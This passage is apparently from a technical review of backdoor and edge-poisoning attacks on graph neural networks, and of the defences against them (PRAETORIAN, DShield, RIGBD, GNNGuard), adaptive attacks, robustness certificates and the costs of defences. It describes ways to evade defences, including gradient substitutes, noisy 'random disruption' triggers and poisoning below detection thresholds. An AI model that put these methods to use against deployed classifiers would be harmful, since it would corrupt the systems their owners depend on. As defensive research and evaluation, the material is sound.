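The score for *internal correlation* measures how easy it is to guess a node's features from its surroundings. An autoencoder reconstructs the node with its features hidden, and the score is

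$$S_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{(1 - \cos(x, x'))^3}$$

where $x$ holds the true features and $x'$ the reconstruction. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the score is 8. If it is 0.9, the score is 1,000. Outlier detection removes nodes that are hard to reconstruct, while PRAETORIAN suspects those that are unusually easy. DPGBA trains its triggers to avoid looking like outliers, which may be why this score exposes them.

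The *external influence* score measures how much hiding a node's features changes the predictions for its neighbours. PRAETORIAN averages this change over the neighbours, measuring it with KL divergence and a symmetric version of KL.

The defence then proceeds as follows:

1. Combine the two scores and spread them along the edges, so that a suspicious trigger raises the score of the node it is attached to.
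2. Rank the labelled nodes, find the largest gap between neighbouring scores in the top 10%, and keep the nodes above it.
3. Group these nodes by label and ignore groups of fewer than five. If none are left, stop the search and skip the unlearning step.
4. If one label remains, continue down the ranking and add nodes with that label until three nodes in a row have a different one. If several remain, keep the groups separate.
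5. Look near each group for trigger nodes with equally high scores.
6. Train a new model without the detected nodes, while also training it *not* to give them the target label. This second part is called unlearning.

Being able to stop at step 3 helps on clean graphs. PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes on clean versions of Cora and Flickr, and an average of 2.2 nodes on PubMed and 3.2 on OGB-arXiv.

Both scores are necessary, as these success rates show:

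| Attack and graph | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arXiv | 95.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arXiv | 0.02% | 92.65% | 0.00% |
| UGBA, PubMed | 54.40% | 4.08% | 3.67% |
| UGBA, OGB-arXiv | 0.16% | 99.06% | 0.05% |

The paper's text describes internal correlation as weak against UGBA. That holds on PubMed, but on OGB-arXiv it is the score that works.

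Across the SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks on four graphs, the average attack success rate was 0.55% with PRAETORIAN and 85.01% without a defence. With the rival defences, it was 35.05% for GNNGuard, 53.19% for outlier detection, 55.40% for RIGBD and 62.33% for Prune. These averages support the introduction's figure of 35% or more for rival defences over the abstract's 20% or more.

The comparison puts Prune and outlier detection at a disadvantage because the experiments applied them only during training, when an owner could also use them to remove triggers from new data. This may explain why GTA succeeded 58.40% of the time on Cora under Prune here, compared with 16% to 18% in three other sets of experiments.

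### Unlearning a trigger and recovering the true class

A backdoor can survive even when a defence finds and deletes most of the poisoned nodes. PRAETORIAN detected more than 90% of poisoned nodes and trigger nodes on average, but after deleting them and retraining as usual, the average attack success rate was still 66.07%. A few missed nodes may be enough for the model to learn the trigger, and some triggers partly work even on clean models.

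RIGBD, DShield and PRAETORIAN all solve this by training the new model away from the target class. A poisoned node's true class is unknown, so they cannot train the model towards it. A triggered node that belongs to class A might therefore move from the attacker's class B to class C, in which case the attack has failed but the prediction is still wrong.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* raises this objection and sets the stricter goal of returning triggered nodes to their pre-attack predictions. It proposes the Defense Recovery Rate to measure this, and a defence called SimGuard that tries to remove triggers from new data as well as from the training graph.

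SimGuard detects triggers because they resemble each other too closely. On Cora, almost all the trigger nodes that GTA attached directly to its targets had practically the same features, and the same was true of DPGBA. A DPGBA trigger may look like a real node on its own, but real nodes don't have near-identical copies. SimGuard therefore looks for dense clusters of similar nodes that all have the same number of edges. UGBA's triggers vary more, so SimGuard also measures how far each node's features are from those of known clean nodes. It then uses the triggers it has found to train a detector that can check new data quickly.

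### Conflicting results for the same defences

Published rates for a defence can depend heavily on who ran the test. The table compares success rates from the RIGBD and PRAETORIAN experiments:

| Defence | Attack and graph | Zhang and colleagues | *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | GTA, Cora | 0.04% | 98.49% |
| GNNGuard | UGBA, PubMed | 98.97% | 8.26% |
| GNNGuard | UGBA, OGB-arXiv | 95.21% | 97.71% |
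| RIGBD | UGBA, Cora | 0.01% | 92.53% |
| RIGBD | UGBA, OGB-arXiv | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| RIGBD | GTA, OGB-arXiv | 0.01% | 94.64% |
| RIGBD | DPGBA, Flickr | 0.00% | 85.66% |

The number of poisoned nodes may explain some of this. The RIGBD experiments poisoned 40 nodes on Cora and 160 on PubMed, while the PRAETORIAN experiments poisoned 10 and 40. With fewer poisoned nodes, a clean node is more likely to reach the top of RIGBD's ranking and lead RIGBD to pick the wrong target class.

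But both teams poisoned 160 nodes on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arXiv, so the poisoning budget can't explain the last two rows. Differences in how each team tuned the attacks or implemented RIGBD are more likely causes. Each paper also reports its own defence as nearly perfect. Until someone reruns RIGBD and PRAETORIAN on the same poisoned graphs, the only evidence that PRAETORIAN is better comes from a single set of experiments.

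Results also conflict for ABL, a defence from image classification that looks for examples the model learns unusually fast. On Cora, UGBA succeeded against it 15.13% of the time in the RIGBD experiments and 97.42% of the time in those of Yu and colleagues.

### Why edge attacks and backdoors need separate tests

A defence that protects accuracy may do nothing against a backdoor. GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs in GAB, but in the PRAETORIAN experiments the UGBA backdoor attack still succeeded against it 97.83% of the time on Flickr and 97.71% on OGB-arXiv. The attacks in GAB can link a target only to existing nodes, and on a homophilous graph the nodes that do harm usually have different features from the target. A backdoor attacker creates the trigger nodes and can give them whatever features will get past GNNGuard.

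RIGBD, DShield and PRAETORIAN look for a group of nodes that share a label and a suspicious pattern. Nettack changes a few edges around one node and no labels, so it creates no such group and these defences will probably miss it. The main experiments on the three defences include no attacks of this kind.

The measures for poisoning and backdoor attacks aren't interchangeable either. A backdoored model can still have a low misclassification rate on nodes without triggers, and a model that gives every node the same class can have an attack success rate of zero.

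GNNGuard is the strongest baseline for edge attacks on homophilous graphs. RUNG and GRAND are better comparisons on heterophilous graphs, as long as the evaluator reports the model's clean accuracy with each result. For backdoors, Prune and outlier detection are simple baselines, and an evaluator should apply them to both training and test data. Any test of subgraph triggers should include RIGBD and PRAETORIAN, ideally on the same poisoned graphs. DShield is the most important defence to include if the attacker can change features while keeping the true labels.

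## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most attacks in the comparisons so far were designed against an undefended model, and the evaluator then applies the same changes to a defended one. This gives only an upper bound on robustness. If the strongest of five attacks leaves 80 of 100 target nodes correctly classified, the strongest possible attack would leave at most 80 and perhaps far fewer. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that at least some number of predictions can't change.

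An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to tighten the upper bound on robustness. For example, an attacker who knows that the owner deletes edges between dissimilar nodes can limit the search to edges between similar nodes.

### How Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defences

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* showed how much it matters whether an edge attacker knows the defence. Hardly any earlier work had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence being tested. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, before running any experiments.

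Four of the seven, GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard, GRAND and RobustGCN, are also in GAB. The others are:

- **SVD-GCN**, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation. This keeps the graph's main patterns and drops small irregularities.
- **ProGNN**, which adjusts the graph's edges while it trains the model, favouring a sparse graph with similar neighbours.
- **Soft-Median-GDC**, which replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so a few extreme neighbours have little effect.

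The attacker knows the data, the model, its parameters and the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates and which changes it would block.
2. Try simple attacks, such as reusing false edges designed for a similar model, or testing every single edge change and keeping the best.
3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. For poisoning, this means differentiating through its training, as Metattack does.
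4. Replace or remove parts of the defence that give useless gradients, such as a hard threshold for deleting edges. Put them back for the final test.
5. Choose a loss that rewards new misclassifications.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its learning rate.

Step 5 matters because the usual classification loss keeps rising for nodes the model already gets wrong, so an attacker can waste budget on them. For attacks on the whole test set, one remedy is to apply tanh to each node's classification margin. Pushing a correctly classified node's margin from 0.5 to −0.5 then changes the loss by 0.92, while pushing a misclassified node's margin from −5 to −6 changes it by less than 0.0001.

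SVD-GCN illustrates step 4. Nettack wastes its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removes, and the approximation's gradients are too unstable to guide a better attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used a substitute while searching:

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ \mathrm{Weight}(A)$$

LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's edge changes, and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The weights are high for changes that fit the graph's main patterns, and the defence is likely to keep these changes. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of Cora-ML's edges.

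Against ProGNN, poisoned edges at first worked only if the victim model was trained from the same random seed as the attacker's model. The attackers solved this by training several models from different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the search.

A first working attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for SVD-GCN.

### What the adaptive attacks found

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their tests on Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with five splits each. They tuned every defence, as well as the undefended GCN, to resist the adaptive attacks better without losing clean accuracy. They tested evasion and poisoning, both against the whole test set and against individual nodes. For poisoning individual nodes, they only reused changes designed for evasion, so a dedicated attack might do more damage.

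They summarised each defence across attack budgets by the area under its accuracy curve. For attacks on the whole test set, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

The 40% drop is in the defence's lead over a network without edges, not in its accuracy. Suppose the network without edges is 60% accurate, and a defended model averages 75% under ordinary attacks. If adaptive attacks lower that average to 69% over the same budgets, the lead shrinks from 15 points to 9, which is a 40% drop.

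Almost half the defences did worse than the tuned, undefended GCN, and most of the rest were about as robust. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. GRAND did better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML.

The most effective attack also depended on the setting. PGD was usually strongest for evasion against the whole test set, while Metattack and Meta-PGD were strongest for poisoning. The greedy search through single edge changes was usually strongest against individual nodes.

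The defences were also vulnerable to different changes to the graph. Adding edges to high-degree nodes worked well against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. This makes sense for GNNGuard, which can ignore added edges but can't restore deleted ones.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a first test for new defences. If any of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case, and researchers don't need to design a new attack to show it. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the graphs weren't designed against the new defence. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed against it. When the team tried the attack designed for each model on all the others, the attack designed for the model being tested was the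 strongest in 15 of 16 cases. The collection contains only edge changes, so it can't test a defence against backdoors.

### Why GAB leaves fully adaptive attacks out

Only some later papers use adaptive testing. The DShield and PRAETORIAN papers each include attacks designed against their own defence, but the 2026 tests of CoLAT, a defence against false labels, include no attacks designed against it.

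Ngo and colleagues cite the warning from Mujkanovic and colleagues and test a version of PR-BCD that they optimise directly against defended models. They leave out attacks designed to bypass a particular defence's core mechanism because, they say, GAB models a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything, but a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge is less likely to have a weakness that someone else could find. A non-adaptive attack shows only how well a defence blocks a narrow set of changes, and another attacker may try different ones.

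Ngo and colleagues report only marginal differences between the two versions of PR-BCD. This is weak evidence that adaptive attacks add little, because optimising a standard attack against the defended model is only step 3 of the six. If the defence deletes edges below a threshold, the attack may get no useful gradient for those edges, and its failure can look like robustness. GNNGuard, the best defence in GAB on homophilous graphs, was not one of the two defences that kept an advantage under the stronger attacks. GAB's ranking is therefore useful for comparing defences against attackers who don't know which defence is in use, but it shouldn't be used to support claims about worst-case robustness.

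### Adaptive attacks on DShield

Yu and colleagues call five attacks adaptive, but only two of them, AdaDA and AdaCA, are designed to defeat DShield's detection method. These two are redesigned versions of UGBA and GCBA.

In AdaDA, the attacker trains a self-supervised model like DShield's alongside the trigger generator, and penalises triggers that leave poisoned nodes far from real members of the target class. AdaCA uses a similar penalty, but measures distance after UMAP has compressed the features.

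With DShield, AdaDA's success rate fell from 84.51% to 4.43% on Cora, from 94.25% to zero on Flickr and from 86.67% to 5.89% on OGB-arXiv. On PubMed, it fell only from 88.72% to 32.61%, but that is below the attack's 40.23% success rate on a model trained without poison, so it isn't good evidence that the attack got past DShield. AdaCA's success rate with DShield was at most 5.85% on each of the four graphs, though on OGB-arXiv it was only 19.57% even without a defence.

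Yu and colleagues point out that the attacker has to finish the triggers before DShield trains its models on the poisoned graph, so the attacker can't know those models' parameters. This makes the attack harder, but every poisoning attacker faces the same problem. Metattack handles it by differentiating through training, and the attack on ProGNN did so by using several models. Yu and colleagues don't report trying either method.

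The tests also leave DShield's other assumptions largely untested. For each label, DShield assumes that the largest cluster of nodes is clean, which could fail if poisoned nodes outnumber clean ones. The tests on Cora stop at 30 poisoned nodes, while its 541 labels average 77 for each of the seven classes. On a graph with only 20 labels per class, an attacker would need far fewer poisoned nodes to outnumber the clean ones.

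### Adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests PRAETORIAN more thoroughly, with five kinds of adaptive attack. The table gives success rates for four of them:

| Attack | No defence | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|
| One-node trigger, true labels (DPGBA) | 53.74% | 18.09% |
| One-node trigger, true labels (UGBA) | 92.18% | 6.76% |
| Partial knowledge of the defence (DPGBA) | 72.26% | 2.96% |
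| Full knowledge of the defence (DPGBA) | 98.09% | 0.00% |
| Weak triggers in training, strong ones at test time (SBA) | 85.26% | 0.00% |
| Several target classes (DPGBA) | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Several target classes (UGBA) | 96.0% | 2.2% |

The one-node attacks are designed to weaken both of PRAETORIAN's scores. A single node has no other trigger nodes to correlate with, and a poisoned node that already belongs to the target class may keep its prediction when its trigger is removed. In the hardest case, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes and 26% of the triggers.

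The rates in the first two rows are for 10 poisoned nodes. PRAETORIAN did better when the attacker poisoned more, holding both attacks to 0.44% at 40 nodes. Larger triggers didn't help the attacker either. Success never exceeded 18.1% in any of the clean-label tests.

UGBA's 92.18% success rate without a defence in the PRAETORIAN tests is surprisingly high. In the BA-Logic experiments on Cora, UGBA with true labels succeeded only 15.29% of the time with the same number of poisoned nodes. The difference suggests the PRAETORIAN tests used a strong version of the attack, but someone should reproduce that version before treating it as a standard clean-label test.

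A fifth attack, random disruption, did get past PRAETORIAN. The attacker connects every trigger node directly to the poisoned node and adds noise to the trigger features, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features. The noise hides correlations between trigger nodes, and using many trigger nodes spreads the influence so that no single one stands out.

On Cora, random disruption succeeded at least 80% of the time in some settings, but only with many noisy trigger nodes. The tests used up to 100 trigger nodes for each of 160 poisoned nodes, and at that maximum the attack would add 16,000 nodes to a training graph of about 2,166. Clean accuracy usually fell, though some successful attacks left it close to that of the undefended model. On PubMed, the attack needed large triggers and many poisoned nodes, such as 640.

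An owner who checks feature ranges or node degrees might easily notice such changes, but PRAETORIAN doesn't include these checks. The results are therefore stronger evidence for its claimed trade-off between attack success and stealth than for PRAETORIAN's own ability to stop informed attackers.

### Whether the authors searched hard enough

Researchers have little incentive to break their own defence, so their results are open to doubt. The original papers on SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC included adaptive attacks, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found stronger ones against both defences.

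In the PRAETORIAN results, the attacker with full knowledge succeeded 0.00% of the time and the one with partial knowledge 2.96%, a clear sign that the full-knowledge search was incomplete. More knowledge can't make the best available attack worse, because the attacker could always reuse the less-informed attacker's triggers. That search was a serious attempt, since it ran the whole defence repeatedly and selected triggers by their success afterwards, but it kept the set of trigger nodes fixed and evidently missed better attacks.

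PRAETORIAN ignores suspicious groups of fewer than five nodes with the same label, so an attacker could try to evade it by poisoning only four nodes per target class. The paper doesn't report this attack, but its sensitivity test included poisoned groups that were too small to count. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, raising the minimum from five to 11 increased the average success rate of four attacks from 0.40% to 46.19%. Four poisoned nodes might not be enough to plant a strong backdoor, but the experiment would be easy to run.

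Mujkanovic and colleagues report the strongest result from all attempts at each budget, including attacks with smaller budgets, so a larger budget can never appear to make the attacker weaker. Reporting results this way would prevent some of these problems. A report should also state how long the search ran and which parts of the defence it targeted. An attack by a separate team would be much better evidence.

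### Randomised smoothing as a certificate

A certificate is meant to prove that no stronger attack exists, which searching for attacks can't do. The vote in randomised smoothing can provide one. For poisoning, the owner trains a separate model on each altered copy of the graph, and these models vote.

Suppose each copy keeps any given edge with probability 0.1. An attacker who adds $r$ edges can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them, a share of $1 - 0.9^r$. If 80% of the models vote red on the clean graph, three false edges can change at most 27.1% of the votes. Red still has at least 52.9%, so the prediction can't change. Four edges could change 34.4% and leave red with only 45.6%, so the certificate no longer holds.

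The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single GCN trained on the whole graph. The owner can train only a limited number of models, so the vote shares are estimates and the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Certificates for very wide networks

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) instead certifies the network itself. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to false labels.

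Both methods assume an extremely wide network trained with the soft-margin loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or only narrowly right. Such a network behaves like a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that compares each test node with the labelled ones. With two classes, coded +1 and −1, its prediction for node $t$ is the sign of

$$p_t = \sum_{i} y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$$

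where $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives to that node, and $Q_{ti}$ is the similarity of the two nodes under the neural tangent kernel. The certificate for false labels works as follows:

1. Compute the kernel from the graph and its features.
2. Write down the equations that the weights $\alpha$ must satisfy after training. These describe the result of training exactly, so there is no need to train a new model for every set of labels.
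3. Use an integer-programming solver to search all allowed label flips, together with the weights that each would produce, for the one that pushes $p_t$ furthest towards the opposite sign.
4. Certify the prediction if even this worst case leaves the sign unchanged.

The certificate for features and backdoors adds an approximation. The attacker may change each controlled node's features by a limited amount, and in a backdoor attack may also change the test node. Gosch and colleagues compute a lower and an upper limit for each similarity, then let the attacker choose any value in between. The method never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it can fail to certify a safe one because some combinations of these values may not correspond to any real features.

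The tests used two-class versions of Cora-ML and WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles. Each version had 20 labelled nodes, with 1,215 unlabelled nodes in Cora-ML and 4,640 in WikiCS. Some predictions on these graphs remained certified even when the attacker could make small changes to every labelled node. Some predictions on the full Cora-ML graph were also certified.

### Certified rates for false labels

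The table gives the share of predictions that Sabanayagam and colleagues certified against one shared set of label flips, on two-class versions of the graphs. SGC is a GCN without ReLU, and MLP ignores edges. On Cora-ML, the three budgets correspond to one, two and three false labels out of 20.

| Model | Cora-ML, 5% | Cora-ML, 10% | Cora-ML, 15% | CiteSeer, 5% | CiteSeer, 10% | CiteSeer, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
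| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| SGC | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 69.2% | 50.4% | 41.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 75.2% | 55.2% | 44.0% |
| MLP | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 65.2% | 43.2% | 41.2% |

These rates count predictions that can't change, including wrong ones, so they aren't accuracies. Each run covers only 50 test nodes. The GCN's standard deviation on Cora-ML at 10% was 10.7 points, so most differences between the GNNs are too small to rank them.

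Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why the certified rate on Cora-ML hardly fell as the budget rose from about 15% to 30%, or why the GCN's rate was the same at 20% and 25%.

The gap between upper and lower bounds can be large. At a budget of 20% on the two-class Cora-ML graph, a certificate that checks each node separately guaranteed none of the GNNs' predictions. This certificate allows the attacker a different set of false training labels for each test node, although a real attacker can poison the training set only once. A certificate for a single shared set of flips guaranteed more than 40% of the predictions.

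Suppose an evaluator's attack with the same budget left 70% of predictions unchanged. With the node-by-node certificate, the worst case could be anywhere between 0% and 70%. The shared certificate is exact for the infinitely wide network, so if it gave 45%, the evaluator would know that the attack had missed 25 percentage points of possible damage.

For feature changes, Gosch and colleagues compared their certificate with a gradient attack that differentiated through training. The two bounds were close for small changes, but the gap between them grew for larger ones, partly because the certificate uses an approximation.

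### What the certificates cover

A certificate for the theoretical model, which is infinitely wide, is not a guarantee for a typical GCN, which has finite width and trains with a different loss. For a network whose narrowest layer has width $w$, the difference from the theoretical model shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with high probability. That expression is 0.52 at width 64 and 0.22 at width 1,000, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

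Large graphs are another obstacle. The shared certificate needs three yes-or-no variables per label and one per test node, or 110 for 20 labels and 50 test nodes. Labelling 10% of OGB-arXiv would require more than 50,000 variables, and solving time can grow exponentially. Sabanayagam and colleagues say the method is currently limited to graphs the size of Cora-ML or CiteSeer. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also covers ensembles, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each prediction.

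Both kernel-based certificates assume that the attacker cannot add nodes or change edges, so they don't cover the triggers that UGBA and DPGBA attach. They also certify a plain network, without the detection and retraining steps of DShield or PRAETORIAN. The evidence that those two defences are robust still comes from testing them against attacks, and its strength depends on how hard people have tried to break them.

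## Measuring what a defence costs

A defence can stop an attack and still be a bad choice, because it makes the model less accurate or takes too long to run. There are six costs to measure separately:

- accuracy lost on a poisoned graph, which backdoor papers usually report beside the attack success rate (ASR)
- accuracy lost when there was no attack, which they report much less often
- honest nodes and edges removed, which papers on detection sometimes report as precision, the share of flagged nodes that really are poisoned
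- training time and memory, of which time is the more common
- time per prediction, which is rare
- tuning, where papers may list the settings but seldom the time or data needed to choose them

### Accuracy lost on a poisoned graph

The table shows how much clean accuracy changed, in percentage points, when Yu and colleagues added a defence to a GCN under the UGBA attack. XGBD uses an explanation tool to find the small part of the graph behind each prediction, and flags a node if that part alone is enough to produce its label. The two versions of XGBD use different explanation tools.

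| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | +0.38 | +0.18 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Isolate | −2.29 | −0.06 | +0.09 | −0.26 |
| ABL | +0.86 | −0.20 | −0.64 | −1.91 |
| Randomised smoothing | −2.22 | −2.03 | −10.35 | −4.45 |
| XGBD with PGExplainer | +0.97 | −2.59 | −2.79 | +1.05 |
| XGBD with GNNExplainer | +0.12 | −2.38 | −9.88 | −6.78 |
| DShield | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −1.33 |

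Most of these losses are small, but the same defence can lose far more under a different attack. Isolate lost 2.29 points on Cora under UGBA but 47 points under SBA. Prune, which keeps the labels that Isolate discards, lost less than one point under SBA, so discarding the labels probably caused the 47-point loss.

Randomised smoothing lowered the GCN's accuracy on Flickr from 50.86% to 40.51%. With the same defence, the GAT scored 40.35%, almost certainly by giving every node the same class. Smoothing therefore cut the GCN's lead over a constant prediction from about 10 points to less than 0.2.

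DShield reduced accuracy by at most 3.56 points in the main tests, which covered nine attacks on four graphs. Some attacks in the additional tests led to larger drops. On Cora, accuracy fell by 6.30 points under DPGBA and by 7.21 under AdaDA, the attack redesigned to evade DShield. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to training the model to do badly on poisoned nodes, which also harms its predictions for honest nodes because edges connect the two groups.

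An average can hide a large loss in a single case. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, the average loss from outlier detection was 4.0 points over 16 combinations of attack and graph. The loss was 26 points for one combination, GTA on OGB-arXiv, and averaged 2.5 points for the other 15.

### Accuracy lost when there was no attack

Any accuracy a defence loses on a clean graph may matter more than the loss above, because most owners who run a defence will probably have a clean graph. Yu and colleagues don't report DShield's accuracy in this case, but there is reason to expect some loss.

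DShield identifies target classes by how far their suspicion scores are from the median, measured in median absolute deviations. The example command for Cora appears to set the threshold at 2.5. If scores on a clean graph followed a normal distribution, about 4.6% of classes would score above the median by more than that threshold by chance. The chance of at least one such class would be 28% on Cora, which has seven classes, and 85% on OGB-arXiv, which has 40. DShield would then remove clean nodes from that class and train the model away from their true label. Real scores may exceed the threshold less often, but only a test on clean graphs can show whether they do.

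The same paper's accuracies for models trained without poison are a doubtful baseline because they range from 77.5% to 84.7% across five tests on Cora.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests its own defence, PRAETORIAN, on clean graphs. Accuracy didn't change on Cora or Flickr, and fell by 0.04 points on PubMed and 0.22 on OGB-arXiv. For Prune, the best available figure comes from Dai and colleagues, whose clean model lost 3.3 points on OGB-arXiv when they pruned the graph.

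Test results on poisoned graphs can't replace this measurement, partly because their meaning depends on the baseline. PRAETORIAN's accuracy on poisoned graphs averaged 68.83%, which is 0.62 points below an undefended model trained on the clean graph but 0.94 points above one trained on the poisoned graph. The first comparison combines the harm from the attack with the harm from the defence, and the second shows whether the defence is worth using on a poisoned graph, but neither measures the harm from a false alarm.

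Differences this small are also hard to measure. The clean baseline for Flickr varies from 42.87% to 45.29% between the rows for different attacks, even though no attack altered the clean graph.

### Honest nodes and edges removed

Prune deletes mostly genuine edges. Dai and colleagues set it to cut about 10% of edges. Their training graph for OGB-arXiv keeps 80% of the nodes and therefore about 64% of the edges, or 746,000, so Prune deletes roughly 75,000. The UGBA attack adds at most 640 edges, so more than 99% of those Prune deletes are genuine, even if it finds every one that UGBA added.

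Methods that look for poisoned nodes directly can be much more selective. When SBA poisoned 160 nodes on Flickr, PRAETORIAN found all of them with a precision of 96.97%, so it also flagged about five honest nodes. Its lowest precision for poisoned nodes was 91.21%, on Cora under DPGBA. That attack poisoned only ten nodes, so PRAETORIAN flagged about one honest node per run.

A report should give the number of clean *labelled* nodes a defence removes from each class, as well as the total, because the same total can do different amounts of harm. Losing five of Flickr's 17,850 labels hardly matters, but on a graph with 20 labels per class, losing five from the same class would remove a quarter of its training data.

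### Why GNNGuard scored zero on Chameleon

GNNGuard's result on Chameleon, in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, is the clearest case of a robustness score that does not reflect how much information a defence discards. GNNGuard removed all 36,101 edges, leaving each node with only its own features in the GCN formula, so the model became an ordinary neural network that ignores the graph.

The misclassification rate stayed at exactly zero even after retraining, when small random differences would normally flip a few predictions. This is probably because the attacked graph also lost all its edges, so the model trained on the same data as before. With the same random seed, it would then learn the same weights.

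The benchmark needs only 50 correctly classified targets from Chameleon's roughly 1,822 test nodes, so a model with less than 3% accuracy could be included and score zero. Ngo and colleagues don't give GNNGuard's clean accuracy beside this result. It would be useful to compare that accuracy with those of an undefended GCN and a network that never used the edges. If GNNGuard only matched the network without edges, its user would have lost all the benefit of the graph and could have had the same robustness without a defence.

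The paper's main text presents the low rates of other defences on heterophilous graphs as evidence that defences work better there. An appendix instead describes GRAND's fall from 19.05% to 3.33% as a sharp deterioration, and gives it as a 471% decrease (the correct figure is 83%). Here too, readers need clean accuracy to tell which interpretation is right.

### Running time

Yu and colleagues report these running times, in seconds, under the UGBA attack. The second DShield row gives the times with cuML, a library with faster versions of DShield's clustering and dimension-reduction steps.

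| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| ABL | 1.1 | 2.9 | 29.8 | 104 |
| DShield | 64 | 179 | 1,068 | 1,205 |
| DShield with cuML | 18 | 46 | 152 | 181 |
| XGBD with PGExplainer | 120 | 908 | 1,405 | 2,039 |
| XGBD with GNNExplainer | 210 | 1,565 | 733 | 782 |

Slower defences don't always work better. On PubMed, XGBD with GNNExplainer took 26 minutes and left UGBA's ASR at 81.95%, while DShield took three minutes and left it at 2.24%.

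The number of nodes does not predict DShield's running time well. DShield took only 13% longer on OGB-arXiv than on Flickr, although OGB-arXiv has almost twice as many nodes. DShield compares every pair of labelled nodes within a class, and Flickr has 17,850 labelled nodes in only seven classes. If classes were equal in size, the distance tables would have about 46 million entries for Flickr and 21 million for OGB-arXiv, which has 29,091 labelled nodes in 40 classes. The reason XGBD with GNNExplainer took twice as long on PubMed as on OGB-arXiv is less clear.

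PRAETORIAN took about 27 minutes on OGB-arXiv, 26 of them spent scoring nodes. The influence score requires a separate run of the classifier for each node, or well over 100,000 runs on this graph. A faster version recomputes only the predictions that a node can affect and scores 25% fewer nodes, which cut detection time to 5% of the original.

Memory figures are scarcer. PRAETORIAN's memory use peaked at 10.7 GB on OGB-arXiv. Yu and colleagues give no memory figures, and Ngo and colleagues' table of GPU memory covers attacks but not defences. The figures in that table also look doubtful. It lists 329 MB for FGA on PubMed, but FGA stores the full adjacency matrix, which would take about 1.6 GB at four bytes per entry. The 329 MB figure could be right if the matrix was kept outside the GPU.

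Training time is a poor guide to the time per prediction. DShield, RIGBD and PRAETORIAN do their heavy computation before deployment and then use an ordinary GNN, so each prediction should take about as long as without a defence. Randomised smoothing slows prediction if it votes over altered copies, since 100 copies require 100 predictions. GNNGuard recomputes its edge weights at every layer, and Prune has to compare the two ends of each new edge if the owner also uses it on incoming data.

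### Tuning

Tuning can take far longer than training the final model. The first three columns of numbers show Ngo and colleagues' average training times in seconds. The last column multiplies the PubMed time by the number of combinations of settings they tried, assuming that each took the average time and that they ran one at a time. GCORN is a GCN whose weight matrices are constrained to limit the effect of changed inputs.

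| Defence | Cora | PubMed | Squirrel | Combinations | Estimated tuning time for one PubMed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyGNN | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 36 | 1 minute |
| GNNGuard | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 48 | 4 minutes |
| GARNET | 2.6 | 25.8 | 3.5 | 48 | 21 minutes |
| RobustGCN | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 324 | 30 minutes |
| ElasticGNN | 5.0 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 1,296 | 3 hours |
| GCORN | 55.0 | 4,605 | 130.5 | 27 | 35 hours |
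| GRAND | 6.5 | 93.5 | 28.9 | 4,374 | 114 hours |
| RUNG | 130.5 | 4,265 | 46.1 | 216 | 256 hours |

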